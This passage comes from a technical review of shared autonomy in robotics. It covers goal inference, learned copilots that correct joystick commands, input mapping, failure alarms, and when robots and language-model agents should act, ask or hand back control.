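The assumption that the goal stays fixed is the easiest to relax. Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest allowing some probability that the person changes their mind, which only requires a different transition rule in the hidden-state model. In the earlier example of the cup and bowl, each push made one goal $e^{0.5}$ times as likely relative to the other. If the goal can also switch with a probability of 1% at every step, about seven pushes towards the bowl are enough to make it the likelier goal, however long the person has steered towards the cup.

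Even with a switching probability, the system can only consider goals already on its list, but the particle filter of Fu and colleagues can add new ones, such as putting food in an oven that the person has just opened.

### If the person reacts to the help

The assumption that people ignore the assistance was already false in the grasping study. Javdani and colleagues proposed replacing it by modeling the interaction as a game in which each side adapts to the other.

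Javdani later tried the simpler remedy of learning how each user responds to help. The system starts from a model of how the person steers alone. It then makes the smallest change to that model, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), that makes its average predictions match the person's recorded behaviour on certain features. These include whether the person has recently opposed the assistance and whether they make moves that are useful only if the system helps.

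The planner uses this model to simulate what the person and the system would do over the next few steps. If an assisting action would probably make the person resist, the planner penalizes the action for that conflict. After each trial, the system retrains the model on all the data so far, because a new way of helping may change how the person behaves.

Javdani tested this with online participants who steered a robot through a grid with walls and slow squares. They could move along only one axis at a time, and the system helped by switching the axis. When the system used the learned model instead of the model that ignored assistance, participants reached their goals more efficiently and undid its switches less often. The result shows that the idea works in principle, but a grid with two control modes is much simpler than a robot arm.

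People also react to what they think the robot is doing, and early help makes this hard to judge. A movement that suits every goal gives no clue about which one the system thinks is likeliest. *Legible Shared Autonomy* describes assistance that gives up some efficiency to make this clear. If $g^*$ is the likeliest goal, the system gives a movement $a$ a higher score the larger this difference is:

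$$\log P(a \mid x, g^*) - \max_{g \ne g^*} \log P(a \mid x, g)$$

Both probabilities come from the model of how a person would steer. The score is high when a person heading for $g^*$ would plausibly make the movement and a person heading for any other goal would not. The system adds this score, with a chosen weight, to a measure of progress. In tests with 20 people in simulation and 15 with a real arm, people understood the robot's belief better and used less control effort than with standard assistance. The system can only reveal a most likely goal once it has identified one, and until then shared progress is the best help it can give.

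### If the cost function is wrong

The hand-written cost function causes the most troublesome failures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis searched for them using the public code for hindsight optimisation. In each search, their program tried 10,000 scenarios, varying where bottles stood on a simulated table and how accurately a simulated person steered. It kept the slowest case it found for each combination of bottle spacing and steering error.

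Some failures were predictable, such as when the person's steering was very noisy and tended towards the wrong bottle. But the arm also failed when one bottle stood close behind another and the person steered almost perfectly towards the rear one. It stopped at the front bottle and stayed there while the person kept steering towards the one behind.

The cause is the part of the cost function that shrinks near a goal. Suppose each step costs 1 when the hand is more than 10 cm from a bottle, and within 10 cm the cost falls steadily to zero at the bottle. The hand is 2 cm short of the front bottle and 12 cm short of the rear one, and the person pushes forward at half speed. If they want the rear bottle, the push makes half the progress it could, an excess cost of 0.5. If they want the front bottle, the excess is only about 0.1, because steps near the goal cost less. Each such push therefore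 makes the front bottle about 1.5 times as likely relative to the rear one, even though the person is heading for the rear one. Letting go of the stick is worse, multiplying the odds in favor of the front bottle by about 2.2.

Once the belief favours the front bottle, the assistance pulls towards it and can cancel a gentle push. Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that pushing as hard as possible frees the arm, so a real user could always reach the rear bottle, but only by pushing against the assistance. Removing the shrinking part of the cost also fixed the problem. But that part helps people line up the hand, so Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggest keeping it and setting the distance at which it starts according to how far apart the objects are.

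They also ran policy blending in a scene with an obstacle, where it sometimes caused collisions when the person and the system chose opposite sides, as Trautman's theorem predicts. Hindsight optimisation avoided the obstacle. In that comparison, however, hindsight optimisation used the person's inputs only as evidence of the goal and the system chose every movement, so the person gave up direct control in exchange for safety.

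A learned assistant such as BRACE does not plan with hand-written cost functions. Farhadi and colleagues report that BRACE finished 23% faster than sequential methods when the goal was very uncertain. They did not compare it with hindsight optimisation, so it is unclear whether learning works better than planning in this setting.

No choice of $\delta$ or $c$ would have fixed the camera errors in the feeding study, because the cost function rewarded moving the fork to the bite's recorded position. Suppose that position is 2 cm to the left of the real bite, and the cost shrinks over the last 10 cm as before. When the fork is over the real bite, the assistance pulls it left at a fifth of full strength. The person has to keep pushing right to hold the fork still, and if they let go to change joystick modes, it drifts left.

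## Learned assistants that correct or reinterpret commands

Planning methods like hindsight optimisation need models of how the robot moves and how the person steers, and a list of goals the person might have. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without all three. Their assistant learns by trial and error from a score for how well each attempt went. They call the assistant a copilot and the person a pilot, and later work kept both terms.

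Their main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player lands a small spacecraft between two flags using a main engine and two side thrusters. Only the player can see the flags. The copilot can learn to keep the craft upright without help, but it has to rely on the player's commands to determine where to land.

### Learning what an action is worth

The score has two parts. One is a fixed penalty for things like speed and tilt, which are bad wherever the player wants to land. The other depends on what the player wants, and can be as simple as a button press at the end of the flight to report success or failure.

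The copilot treats the player's command like one more sensor reading. If $s$ is the craft's position, speed and tilt, and $u$ is the command, the copilot observes the pair $\tilde s = (s, u)$. Over many flights, a neural network can learn that "left" commands tend to go with landing sites on the left, without anyone having defined a landing site.

Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, then estimates how good each action is. For each step it has recorded, it moves its estimate towards

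$$Q(\tilde s, a) = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\tilde s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $\tilde s'$ is the next observation, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Higher values are better, whereas lower values of $Q_g$ were better in hindsight optimisation. The network updates only between flights because updating during a flight could make the controls lag.

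### The tolerance rule

A copilot that always took the highest-valued action would often ignore the player, and people steer badly when their commands have no visible effect. Reddy and colleagues' copilot instead discards the actions that are much worse than the best one. Of those that remain, it executes the one closest to the player's command. An action $a$ is acceptable if

$$Q'(\tilde s, a) \ge (1-\tau)\,Q'(\tilde s, a^*), \qquad Q'(\tilde s, a) = Q(\tilde s, a) - \min_b Q(\tilde s, b)$$

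where $a^*$ is the best action and $\tau$ is the tolerance, from 0 to 1. At 0 the copilot always takes the best action, and at 1 the player's command always passes.

Suppose the craft is falling too fast and has four options:

| Action | Value | Acceptable at $\tau = 0.2$ | Acceptable at $\tau = 0.6$ |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Right, engine on | 10 | yes | yes |
| Left, engine on | 9 | yes | yes |
| Left, engine off | 4 | no | yes |
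| Right, engine off | 0 | no | no |

The player chooses "left, engine off", which has a value of 4. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs a value of at least 8, so the copilot overrides the command. It picks "left, engine on" because that keeps the player's direction, even though "right, engine on" has a higher value. With a tolerance of 0.6, the minimum is 4, so the copilot leaves the command unchanged.

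Subtracting the lowest value makes the rule work when values are negative. Without the subtraction, if all four values were 11 lower, the best would be −1, and 80% of that is −0.8, which no action reaches. But subtracting the lowest value also means that one disastrous action can let poor ones pass. If the worst action were worth −90 instead of 0, the adjusted values would be 100, 99, 94 and 0, and "left, engine off" would pass even at a tolerance of 0.2.

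### From simulated pilots to a real drone

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots, which they made by corrupting a well-trained one. One of these, the laggy pilot, repeated its previous action 85% of the time. With the copilot, its success rate rose from 15% to 29% and its crash rate fell from 75% to 19%. About half of the assisted flights ended in neither success nor a crash, so the copilot was much better at preventing crashes than at reaching the flags. Without a pilot, the copilot succeeded in under 3% of flights.

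Twelve people then played 30 games alone and 30 with a copilot, in a version of the game with sturdier landing legs. The copilot had trained without a pilot and then adapted to each person's play. Every participant landed successfully more often and crashed less often with the copilot than alone. The pairs also landed successfully more often than the copilot did alone, but they crashed more often. Players found that the copilot was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the craft too readily when they wanted it to descend.

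In a small test with a real quadrotor, four people had to land on a pad with the drone's camera pointing at a particular object, such as a red chair. The copilot received the pad's position but no information about the object. Success rose significantly with the copilot, though four participants are very few. The tolerance was 1 while a person pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the person and the copilot took turns controlling the drone. People typically turned the camera towards the object first and then let the copilot fly to the pad.

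When a goal list and a roughly correct model of the pilot were available, Bayesian goal inference worked better with the laggy pilot than giving the assistant the pilot's raw commands. Learning without a goal list or pilot model is therefore a fallback for when nobody can supply them.

### Help that suits the wrong pilot

Doing without a user model does not make a copilot neutral between users, because it learns from whoever flies during training. Reddy and colleagues showed this by training copilots with one simulated pilot and testing them with another. Besides the laggy pilot, they used a noisy one that took random actions 30% of the time and a "sensor" pilot that fired the side thrusters towards the landing site but never used the main engine. These are the success rates over 100 flights:

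| Copilot trained with | Sensor pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No pilot | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor pilot | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy pilot | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy pilot | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The copilot trained with the laggy pilot never succeeded with the sensor pilot. Laggy and noisy pilots usually give the right command, but the sensor pilot's commands only indicate a direction, and following them literally would cause a crash. The sensor pilot did best with a tolerance of zero, while the laggy and noisy pilots did best at around 0.5.

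The failure was mostly in one direction, since the copilot trained with the sensor pilot helped the other pilots about as well as copilots trained with them did. That copilot's 46% may depend heavily on the training settings, because the same pairing reached only 6% in another of the paper's experiments.

Randomly corrupting an expert's actions does not reproduce every kind of error people make. For example, people sometimes act on false beliefs about how a vehicle responds, which Reddy has studied separately.

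### The smallest correction

Reddy and colleagues' rule chooses from a short list of actions, but a real joystick can command any amount of thrust. Schaff and Walter (2020), in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*, have the copilot add a correction $c$, called a residual, to the person's command, so the craft executes $u + c$. Training looks for the smallest corrections that keep the craft safe enough:

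$$\min\; \mathbb{E}\,\|c\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad J \ge d$$

$J$ is the expected total of a reward that does not depend on the goal, given mainly for not crashing or flying out of bounds, and $d$ is the minimum required level. If the copilot were not also trained to keep its corrections small, it could satisfy a rule against collisions by cancelling every command and staying put. During training, a multiplier raises the weight of safety while $J$ is below $d$ and lowers it once the craft is safe enough, so that the corrections can shrink.

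The copilot needs no feedback about the person's goal, and the person can change goals at any time or invent new ones. Training requires a pilot for 100 million time steps, so Schaff and Walter recorded nine novices playing Lunar Lander, trained a neural network to imitate each one, and used these networks as the pilots during training.

The imitators crashed in 99.6% of their flights alone and in 98.8% with a copilot trained on the laggy pilot. With a copilot trained on the imitators themselves, they crashed in only 1.5% of flights, but they landed between the flags in just 0.3%. Sixteen real people using the same copilot succeeded about 90% of the time. The imitators apparently made enough human-like mistakes to be useful for training, although they could not find the landing site.

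The same 16 people also flew to targets in mid-air, a task the copilot had not trained on, and again did significantly better with its help. In both tasks they rated the copilot as more consistent than a placebo that never changed their commands, even though the placebo always behaved the same way. Schaff and Walter suggest that the players found the spacecraft itself unpredictable.

A safety rule can also produce a copilot that is safe but of little use. In a drone simulator, the copilot trained with a laggy pilot cut that pilot's crash rate from 23% to under 1%, but the pilot's success rate fell from 68% to 6%. The copilot steadied the drone so strongly that it seldom reached its target. Of 16 people who tried the drone task with a copilot trained on imitators, 11 crashed significantly less often, but only 7 succeeded significantly more often.

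Backman, Kulić and Chung (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, trained their assistant with a broader range of simulated pilots. They generated a new pilot for every landing, with random levels of skill, speed, aggressiveness and willingness to follow the assistant. A compliant pilot changes its estimate of the platform's location when the assistant flies somewhere else, so the training includes pilots that react to the assistant's help.

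Their algorithm trains one network to choose actions and another, the critic, to score them. Only the first is needed in flight, so during training they also gave the critic information about which platform the simulated user wanted. An assistant trained without this information ended training at 55% correct and safe landings, a level that versions trained with it reached in the first 22% of training.

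Twenty-eight people then tried to land a real drone on one of nine platforms. They stood about 11 metres from the middle platform, a distance at which depth is hard to judge. The drone followed the average of the person's and the assistant's velocity commands. Although the assistant had trained only in simulation, it raised the landing success rate from 51.4% to 98.2%. This is stronger evidence than any result from a game, but landing on a flat platform is a narrow task, and a designer can anticipate most of the ways a pilot might approach it.

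### Adding noise and removing it

A reinforcement-learning copilot needs a reward and a pilot to train with. In *To the Noise and Back*, Yoneda, Sun and colleagues (2023) replaced both with recordings of good behaviour. They trained an automated expert to reach many different goals, recorded what it did, and deleted the goals from the records. The remaining data contain skilled actions for each situation, whatever the goal.

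A diffusion model learns from such a collection by adding random noise to each action in many small steps and training a network to undo them. Starting from pure noise, the trained network would produce a skilled action towards an arbitrary goal. To keep the person's intention, the copilot starts from their command $u$ and adds only part of the noise:

$$\tilde u = \sqrt{m_k}\,u + \sqrt{1-m_k}\,\epsilon$$

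Here $\epsilon$ is random noise with a variance of 1, and $m_k$ falls from nearly 1 after the first step to nearly 0 after the last. The network then removes the noise over the same number of steps, $k$, which moves the command towards what an expert might do.

Suppose that in some position experts push fully left (−1) or fully right (+1), depending on their goal, and the person pushes gently left (−0.4). With $m_k = 0.96$, the noisy command still points left 97.5% of the time, so the network will nearly always strengthen the push to the left. With $m_k = 0.2$, it points right 42% of the time, and denoising could then produce a full push to the right and send the craft to the wrong place.

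Yoneda and colleagues use "fidelity" for closeness to the person's command and "conformity" for closeness to expert behaviour. Adding little noise keeps fidelity high but limits how far the network can change a bad command. With maximum noise, their assistant steered a simulated pilot smoothly to the left and right goals equally often, although the pilot always wanted the left one. In Lunar Lander, success rose and then fell as noise increased, while crashes kept decreasing.

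With noise added for 40% of the steps, a laggy pilot's success rose from 21% to 75% and a noisy pilot's from 21% to 68%. Correction can slightly reduce performance when the pilot doesn't need it. In a block-pushing task, the copilot lowered an expert's success from 99% to 95%.

Seventeen people playing alone landed successfully in 1.8% of games. With the copilot, they landed in 32.4% and crashed in 61%. In a test on a real robot arm, 14 people placed a disc on one of two posts. The copilot raised their success rate from 89% to 100%, and the average attempt took about 144 steps instead of 209.

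The method assumes that the recordings include what the person wants to do, even though it has no list of goals. If someone wants to land somewhere that no recording covers, the method may shift their commands towards places that the recordings do cover.

### Intervening only when every goal agrees

Yoneda and colleagues' copilot processes every command, including the good ones. McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, added a rule for when to use it. Their system (which BRACE later outperformed on its cursor task) compares the copilot's action $a_c$ with the person's action $u$ under every possible goal:

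$$A = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \operatorname{sign}\big(Q(s,a_c \mid g) - Q(s,u \mid g)\big)$$

$G$ is the set of goals, and $Q$ comes from an expert trained with the goals visible. The copilot acts only if $A = 1$, which means its action is better for every goal in $G$.

Suppose there are three landing pads, and the copilot's action is worth 5, 6 and 7 for the first, second and third pads. If the person's action is worth 2, 3 and 1, the copilot takes over because the person's action is worse for every pad. If the person's action is worth 8, 3 and 1, $A$ is only 1/3 and the person's command stands, because they may want the first pad. With equal probabilities for the pads, hindsight optimisation would choose the copilot's action in this second case, because its average value is 6 and that of the person's action is 4.

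Eight people played Lunar Lander under three kinds of control without being told which was which:

| Control | Success | Crash | Time ran out | Landed off the pad |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 14.0% | 85.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Diffusion copilot always on | 68.2% | 3.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| IDA | 91.7% | 8.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The always-on copilot crashed least, but it often kept people from landing or took them to the wrong place. With IDA, people felt that their inputs mattered about as much as when they flew alone. In a second game, where a simulated arm had to touch targets that could appear anywhere, a noisy pilot hit 1.6 targets a minute alone, 3.3 with IDA and none with the always-on copilot.

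Comparing Lunar Lander results across studies is risky. People reached 32% with a constant diffusion copilot in Yoneda and colleagues' study and 68% in this one, but the two studies differed in landing sites, amount of practice and possibly noise level.

McMahan and colleagues prove that IDA does no worse than a nearly perfect pilot alone, and no worse than the copilot when the pilot is nearly as bad as possible. The theorem does not cover the wide range between these extremes, where most people fall. Because IDA requires unanimity across goals, a single far-fetched goal can also block useful help. McMahan and colleagues suggest using a belief about the pilot's goal to drop unlikely ones, but this would bring back some of the goal inference that copilots were meant to avoid.

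The need for an expert value function, here trained in simulation, is a bigger practical obstacle than the need for a set of goals. When the system used the arm's possible next positions as stand-in goals, the noisy pilot still hit 2.9 targets a minute.

### One step instead of many

Removing noise step by step is slow, so Sun, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *FlashBack*, trained a consistency model, a network that jumps straight to the end of the denoising process. A slower "teacher" model first learns to remove noise along a fixed path with no randomness. A "student" model then learns to produce the same output from any two neighbouring points on that path, until it can reach the end in one step. The copilot treats the person's command as an expert action that is already noisy, so it adds no further noise. A setting determines how noisy the command is assumed to be.

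Sun and colleagues argue that this moves a command to the nearest expert action, using the formula for an ideal denoiser:

$$D(u) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u-y_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The $y_i$ are expert actions and $\sigma$ is the assumed amount of noise. The argument holds only when $\sigma$ is small. In the earlier example, with experts at −1 and +1 and a push of −0.4, the formula gives −0.92 for $\sigma = 0.5$ but −0.10 for $\sigma = 2$. The second result is an average that neither expert would choose, like the route into the pillar. A consistency model should do better because it learns where the whole path ends. The path from −0.4 ends at −1 for either value of $\sigma$.

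In Lunar Lander, the one-step copilot raised a noisy pilot's success rate from 26% to 85%, while the diffusion copilot raised it to 56%. The one-step copilot took about 2 milliseconds per action and the diffusion copilot took 18. Both fit within the game's 20 milliseconds per frame, but the difference in speed would matter more with larger networks. The diffusion copilot did better with a "slow" pilot, whose commands were correct but too weak, succeeding 93% of the time compared with 80% for the one-step copilot.

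In a simulation of plugging in a charger with half a millimetre of clearance, the diffusion copilot never succeeded, while the one-step copilot raised a noisy pilot's success rate from 17% to 37%. A variant that also predicts where the person's command is about to take the robot reached 57%.

Ten people used that variant to put pegs into holes with a real robot arm, watching through a camera at the side. They succeeded in 83% of attempts with it and 67% without. Two operators had recorded all the training demonstrations in an hour, which is little work compared with 100 million steps of trial and error. But Sun and colleagues warn that training only on clean demonstrations could make a copilot reject movements that are safe but unusual.

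### Adapting a policy that already exists

Flow models, like the closely related diffusion models, turn noise into actions. *PreferenceFlow* (2026) describes a robot policy that starts from random noise $z$ and follows a learned velocity towards an action $a$. In training, the path between them is a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)z + ta$. If $z$ is 2 and $a$ is −1, the velocity is −3, and ten steps of −0.3 move the sample from 2 to −1.

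When a person intervenes, the system pairs the person's next few actions with those the policy would have produced from the same starting point. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the person could react to each new situation while the policy's sequence was fixed at the start. The pairs show which actions the person prefers, and a gradient derived from them shifts the policy's later samples toward those actions. The policy's parameters stay frozen. *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) likewise leaves the original policy unchanged.

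SAPS, the system from Zhou and colleagues that stacked cups and lifted a pen, also keeps its pretrained vision-language-action model frozen, so nobody has to train a copilot. This kind of model turns images and instructions into movements. Under its agreement rule, SAPS gives the model more weight the closer the model's direction is to the person's. BlenDAgger also uses this agreement as a signal.

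This makes good use of a weak model, which can supply precision wherever its movements agree with the person's. The person can steer it out of a mistake by pushing another way. On the physical tasks, however, simple turn-taking did better. A direction rule also can't separate a correct movement from one towards the wrong object on the same side.

Fu and colleagues point out that SAPS and the copilots improve individual movements but do not infer the person's intended task or plan the steps that follow. These systems may also perform poorly on behaviour unlike anything in their training data.

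### Giving the joystick a new meaning

A copilot corrects a command after the person has given it. Another approach, input mapping, changes what the command means, so that a simple joystick can control a complicated robot arm directly. Hagenow and colleagues counted 16 papers from 2020 to 2024 that used some form of input mapping.

In the method of latent actions, the system learns the mapping from demonstrations. A network called an encoder compresses each recorded arm movement $a$ into two numbers $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild the movement from $z$ and the current state $x$:

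$$z = \operatorname{enc}(x, a), \qquad \hat a = \operatorname{dec}(x, z), \qquad \text{training minimises } \|a - \hat a\|^2$$

After training, the encoder is no longer needed. The joystick's two axes supply $z$, and the decoder turns them into commands for all the arm's joints. If people in the demonstrations tilted a jug by 3 degrees for every centimetre they raised it, a push that raises the jug by 2 centimetres a second could also tilt it by 6 degrees a second. With ordinary mode switching, the person would have to lift the jug, press a button and then tilt it. Decoders for brain-computer interfaces solve a related problem, with neural signals in place of the joystick.

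In any one state, however, the person's two input numbers can produce only a two-dimensional set of the arm's possible movements. If nobody in the demonstrations tilted the jug without lifting it, the person may have no way to do so. A copilot that overrides commands can be set to a higher tolerance so that it overrides fewer of them, but here every input goes through the decoder.

Jeon, Losey and Sadigh combined latent actions with goal inference in 2020. Their system changes what the joystick does as it becomes more confident about the user's goal. The same two axes can first move a fork between pieces of food and later control how it cuts or scoops. This suits tasks like eating, where the user must do more than reach the right object, but a wrong inference also changes what the controls do.

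A person can also use language to choose the mapping more directly. In LILA, which Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues introduced in 2021, the decoder also receives an instruction. If the person asks the robot to put a cereal bowl on a tray, one axis might control the hand's distance from the bowl and the other the hand's angle for grasping it. The person still steers, so the instruction does not have to specify exactly where the bowl should end up.

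LAMS, a system from 2025, keeps the ordinary joystick modes and has a large language model choose between them according to the task. It needs no prior demonstrations, and it uses the person's manual switches as examples for later choices. A wrong choice is easy to undo, because each mode keeps its familiar meaning and the person can press the button to switch modes.

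## Deciding when to act, ask or hand back control

Copilots and input mappings help while the person steers. In traded control, the person and the system take turns, so the system must repeatedly decide whether to carry on alone, ask a question, as CASPER does when it requests confirmation, or return control. Hagenow and colleagues counted traded control in 12 of the 195 papers they examined. Traded control saves the person time only if the robot asks for help at the right moments.

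### What a question is worth

Suppose a wrong guess costs 10, because the robot fetches the wrong cup and has to take it back, and a question costs 1. If $p$ is the probability that the guess is wrong, carrying on costs $10p$ on average. Asking therefore pays when

$$10p > 1, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.1$$

Suppose a robot handling a cup incurs a penalty of 1 for asking a question and 10 for making a mistake, and let $p$ be the probability of a mistake if it doesn't ask. Asking lowers the expected penalty by 2 at $p = 0.3$ and raises it by 0.5 at $p = 0.05$. The robot should ask when $p$ is above the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for a mistake, which is 10% here. If the cup holds hot soup and the penalty for a mistake is 100, the threshold falls to 1%.

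The sum assumes that the answer prevents the error. Asking "which cup?" does nothing for a robot that is likely to drop the cup. Let $q$ be the chance that the robot has the wrong cup in mind and $r$ the chance that it fumbles the grasp. Either failure costs 10, and handing back control costs 4 because the person then has to do the grasp by hand:

| Situation | Carry on | Ask | Hand back |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
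| Both risks small ($q = 0.05$, $r = 0.02$) | 0.69 | 1.20 | 4 |
| Goal unclear ($q = 0.30$, $r = 0.05$) | 3.35 | 1.50 | 4 |
| Grasp unreliable ($q = 0.05$, $r = 0.50$) | 5.25 | 6.00 | 4 |

Each situation has a different best choice, so a single number for "uncertainty" is not enough to choose between a question and a handover.

One answer can also settle many later steps. Suppose a robot puts away ten plates, with an 8% chance of choosing the wrong shelf for each. If it considers only the next step, it will never ask where plates go, because the risk for each plate is below the 10% threshold. But the expected penalty for its mistakes is 8 in total, while asking once would carry a penalty of 1 and could prevent them all.

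The calculation leaves out annoyance, which probably makes the tenth question more of a burden than the first, and the time a person needs to regain awareness. If someone who has been reading takes eight seconds to work out what the arm is doing, and the cup will fall in five, the request comes too late however high $p$ was. The system also needs an accurate estimate of $p$. If it estimates 5% when the true figure is 30%, it carries on with an expected loss of 3, when asking would have meant a loss of 1.

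### What triggers a request

The simplest trigger is a phase of the task that the designer fixes in advance. Some robots in Hagenow and colleagues' survey ask for input such as a grasp position at the start and then work alone. Some surgical systems give the more variable steps to the surgeon. People know when the robot will need them and can plan around it. But some requests are needless, because a system that assigns suturing to the surgeon hands over every suture, even if only a few need a surgeon. Such a system also cannot call for help when something goes wrong in a phase assigned to the robot.

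A confidence trigger responds to the current situation. The system may estimate its chance of success, or ask for help when its planner finds no good solution. Control can then pass back and forth many times as confidence rises and falls. Some designs avoid this by handing over control only once. The person starts the task while the robot watches, and the robot finishes it once it is confident enough. In one manufacturing system, the robot takes over when a learned model predicts that it will be faster than the person. All of these approaches fail when the system is confident but wrong, because nothing triggers a request for help.

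Deviation from a plan is easier to measure, but it tends to produce late requests because the robot has to leave its path before it makes one. If the plan leads to the wrong cup, a robot that follows it exactly never makes a request.

Other systems estimate the person's trust or attention. Hagenow and colleagues describe one that uses measures of trust to decide on takeover requests, and another that lets the robot pass closer to obstacles when the operator is paying close attention. These signals are indirect, because people can trust a robot that is about to fail, or look straight at its arm without understanding what it will do next.

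### Alarms for learned robot policies

Confidence estimates are hard to obtain from the diffusion and flow policies that now control many robots. These policies produce an action in any situation, even one unlike anything in their training data, without estimating the action's probability of success.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built a failure alarm called FIPER from two signals. One measures how unfamiliar the scene is. A small network is trained to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network on scenes from successful runs, and its copies are less accurate on unfamiliar scenes. The other signal measures the policy's uncertainty as the entropy of many sampled action sequences, which is low when they fall into a few tight clusters and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because it is high when a policy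 can pass an obstacle on either side, even though both routes are fine.

FIPER adds up each signal over the last few moments and compares it with a threshold set from 10 to 50 successful runs. Römer and colleagues tested several versions on five tasks, two of them with real robots:

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as share of time limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
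| Both signals, sensitive thresholds | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, strict thresholds | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Either signal, strict thresholds | 93% | 57% | 20% |
| Either signal, sensitive thresholds | 100% | 95% | 2% |

No rule in the table does well on every measure. The last rule catches every failure because it flags almost every run. Römer and colleagues recommend requiring both signals in general, but acting on either signal alone where a failure could hurt someone.

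A rule with a false-alarm rate of 35% may still be worth using. Suppose a robot using the first rule would fail in 10 of 100 runs. It would raise about 9 correct alarms and 32 false ones, so more than three quarters of its requests would be needless. With the earlier costs of 10 and 1, the total would still fall from 100 to about 50 if the person could prevent the failure after every correct alarm. That condition may not hold, since people who have just answered several false alarms may not look closely at the next one.

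The labels used to train an alarm also affect how early it triggers a request for help. In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) trained small networks to trigger these requests based on the uncertainty in each piece of a vision-language-action model's output. A network trained on people's labels of whether each step needed help triggered requests at 47% of the steps in failed runs and 5% of those in successful runs. Its first request in a failed run came after 5.6 steps on average. A network trained only on whether each run succeeded triggered requests at about 11% and 1% of steps, and its first request came after 7.9 steps. Labelling whole runs takes less work and led to fewer needless requests, but the requests came later.

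*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) compares several versions of a model trained on the same data. Where the versions would move in different directions, the model probably lacks knowledge. This measure detected failures with an accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods. The paper also notes that an unfamiliar scene alone does not reliably predict that a broadly trained policy will fail. FIPER's unfamiliarity signal may therefore become less useful as policies get better at handling new scenes. Measuring disagreement can also miss errors, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

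### Unclear instructions and missing skills

A high alarm does not show whether the system should ask a question or hand over the controls. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, designed a system that distinguishes the two cases. The robot's policy proposes ten possible movements, and a learned world model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes in words, such as "the cup ends up in the left bin", then scores how well each fits the person's instruction. It also scores the option "none of the above".

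The scores of such models are often overconfident, so Yuan and colleagues calibrate them with conformal prediction. They collected 80 example tasks with known correct answers and looked for a cut-off score that the correct options would exceed in 85% of cases. In a new situation, the system keeps every option above the cut-off. Suppose it is 0.2:

| Left bin | Right bin | None of the above | What the robot does |
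|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Puts the cup in the left bin |
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | Asks which bin |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.82 | Asks the person to take over and correct the movement |

The method guarantees that the options it keeps will include the correct ones at least 85% of the time, if new situations resemble the examples and the descriptions of the outcomes are accurate. It does not guarantee a short list, and poor scores produce long lists that lead the robot to ask needless questions. When the researchers had the model reason step by step before scoring, it classified nearly everything as ambiguous, and in some tests the robot asked almost every time. Results were better when the model first listed what the person might mean and then scored the outcomes under each meaning.

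Yuan and colleagues tested a real robot arm that put a cup into one of two bins, with 20 trials using clear instructions and 20 using ambiguous ones like "move the cup to a bin". An uncalibrated version of the robot acted and failed in 40% of the ambiguous trials, compared with 10% for the calibrated version. The calibrated version asked for unnecessary help in 5% of the clear trials.

The robot then learned from people's corrections. After this training, its success rate on ambiguous instructions rose from 65% to 80%, and no trial ended with a request for help. The share of trials in which the robot acted and failed also rose, from 10% to 20%, but that is an increase from two trials to four and could easily be chance. Still, a robot that becomes more capable and stops asking for help could make more confident errors than before, and its success rate alone would not show this.

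With the new system, people had to intervene in 6% of the time steps in the cup task, compared with 10% when they watched the robot and stepped in whenever they saw fit, and 16% when disagreement between several policies triggered the requests. In a harder task, inserting a block into a hole, the rates were 5%, 6% and 26%. The comparison somewhat favours the new system, because a whole spoken question counts as a single time step of human effort.

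### One person, several robots

The downside of asking for help also depends on what else the person is doing. If each robot needs a person 10% of the time, independently of the others, five robots take up half of one person's time. At any moment, there is an 8% chance that two or more need help. With ten robots, that chance is 26% and the person has no spare time, so robots would often have to wait.

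One person can therefore supervise more robots when each robot requests help less often. If Yuan and colleagues' rates held for a fleet, ten robots at 6% would need 60% of one person's attention, while ten at 16% would need more than one person. The real limit on robots per person would be lower, because the person has to work out what is happening each time they switch robots.

Hagenow and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the clashes. Hagenow's group learned from expert demonstrations which parts of a task tend to need help, then scheduled the robots so that those parts did not coincide. This again uses a fixed phase of the task as the trigger, but for a better reason, because it makes the robots' needs predictable enough to plan around. Another group relied on people to recognise which robot was in trouble. Its software learned which robots people chose to help when supervising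 a few, and used this to estimate where a person would step in across a larger fleet.

### Turn-taking with software agents

Language-model agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out tasks, face the same three choices. A person gives an instruction, the agent works for a while, and then it either finishes, asks something or waits for approval. The calculation of when to ask is the same as in robotics, but the risks differ. A program can usually wait safely for an answer, unlike a robot arm halfway through pouring. It can often undo an edit, but not a sent email or the deletion of a database that has no backup. The chance of error at which an agent should ask therefore depends on the action. If having to undo an edit is only twice as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should ask when the chance of error is above 50%. If a mistake is a thousand times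 as bad as a question, it should ask when the chance is above 0.1%.

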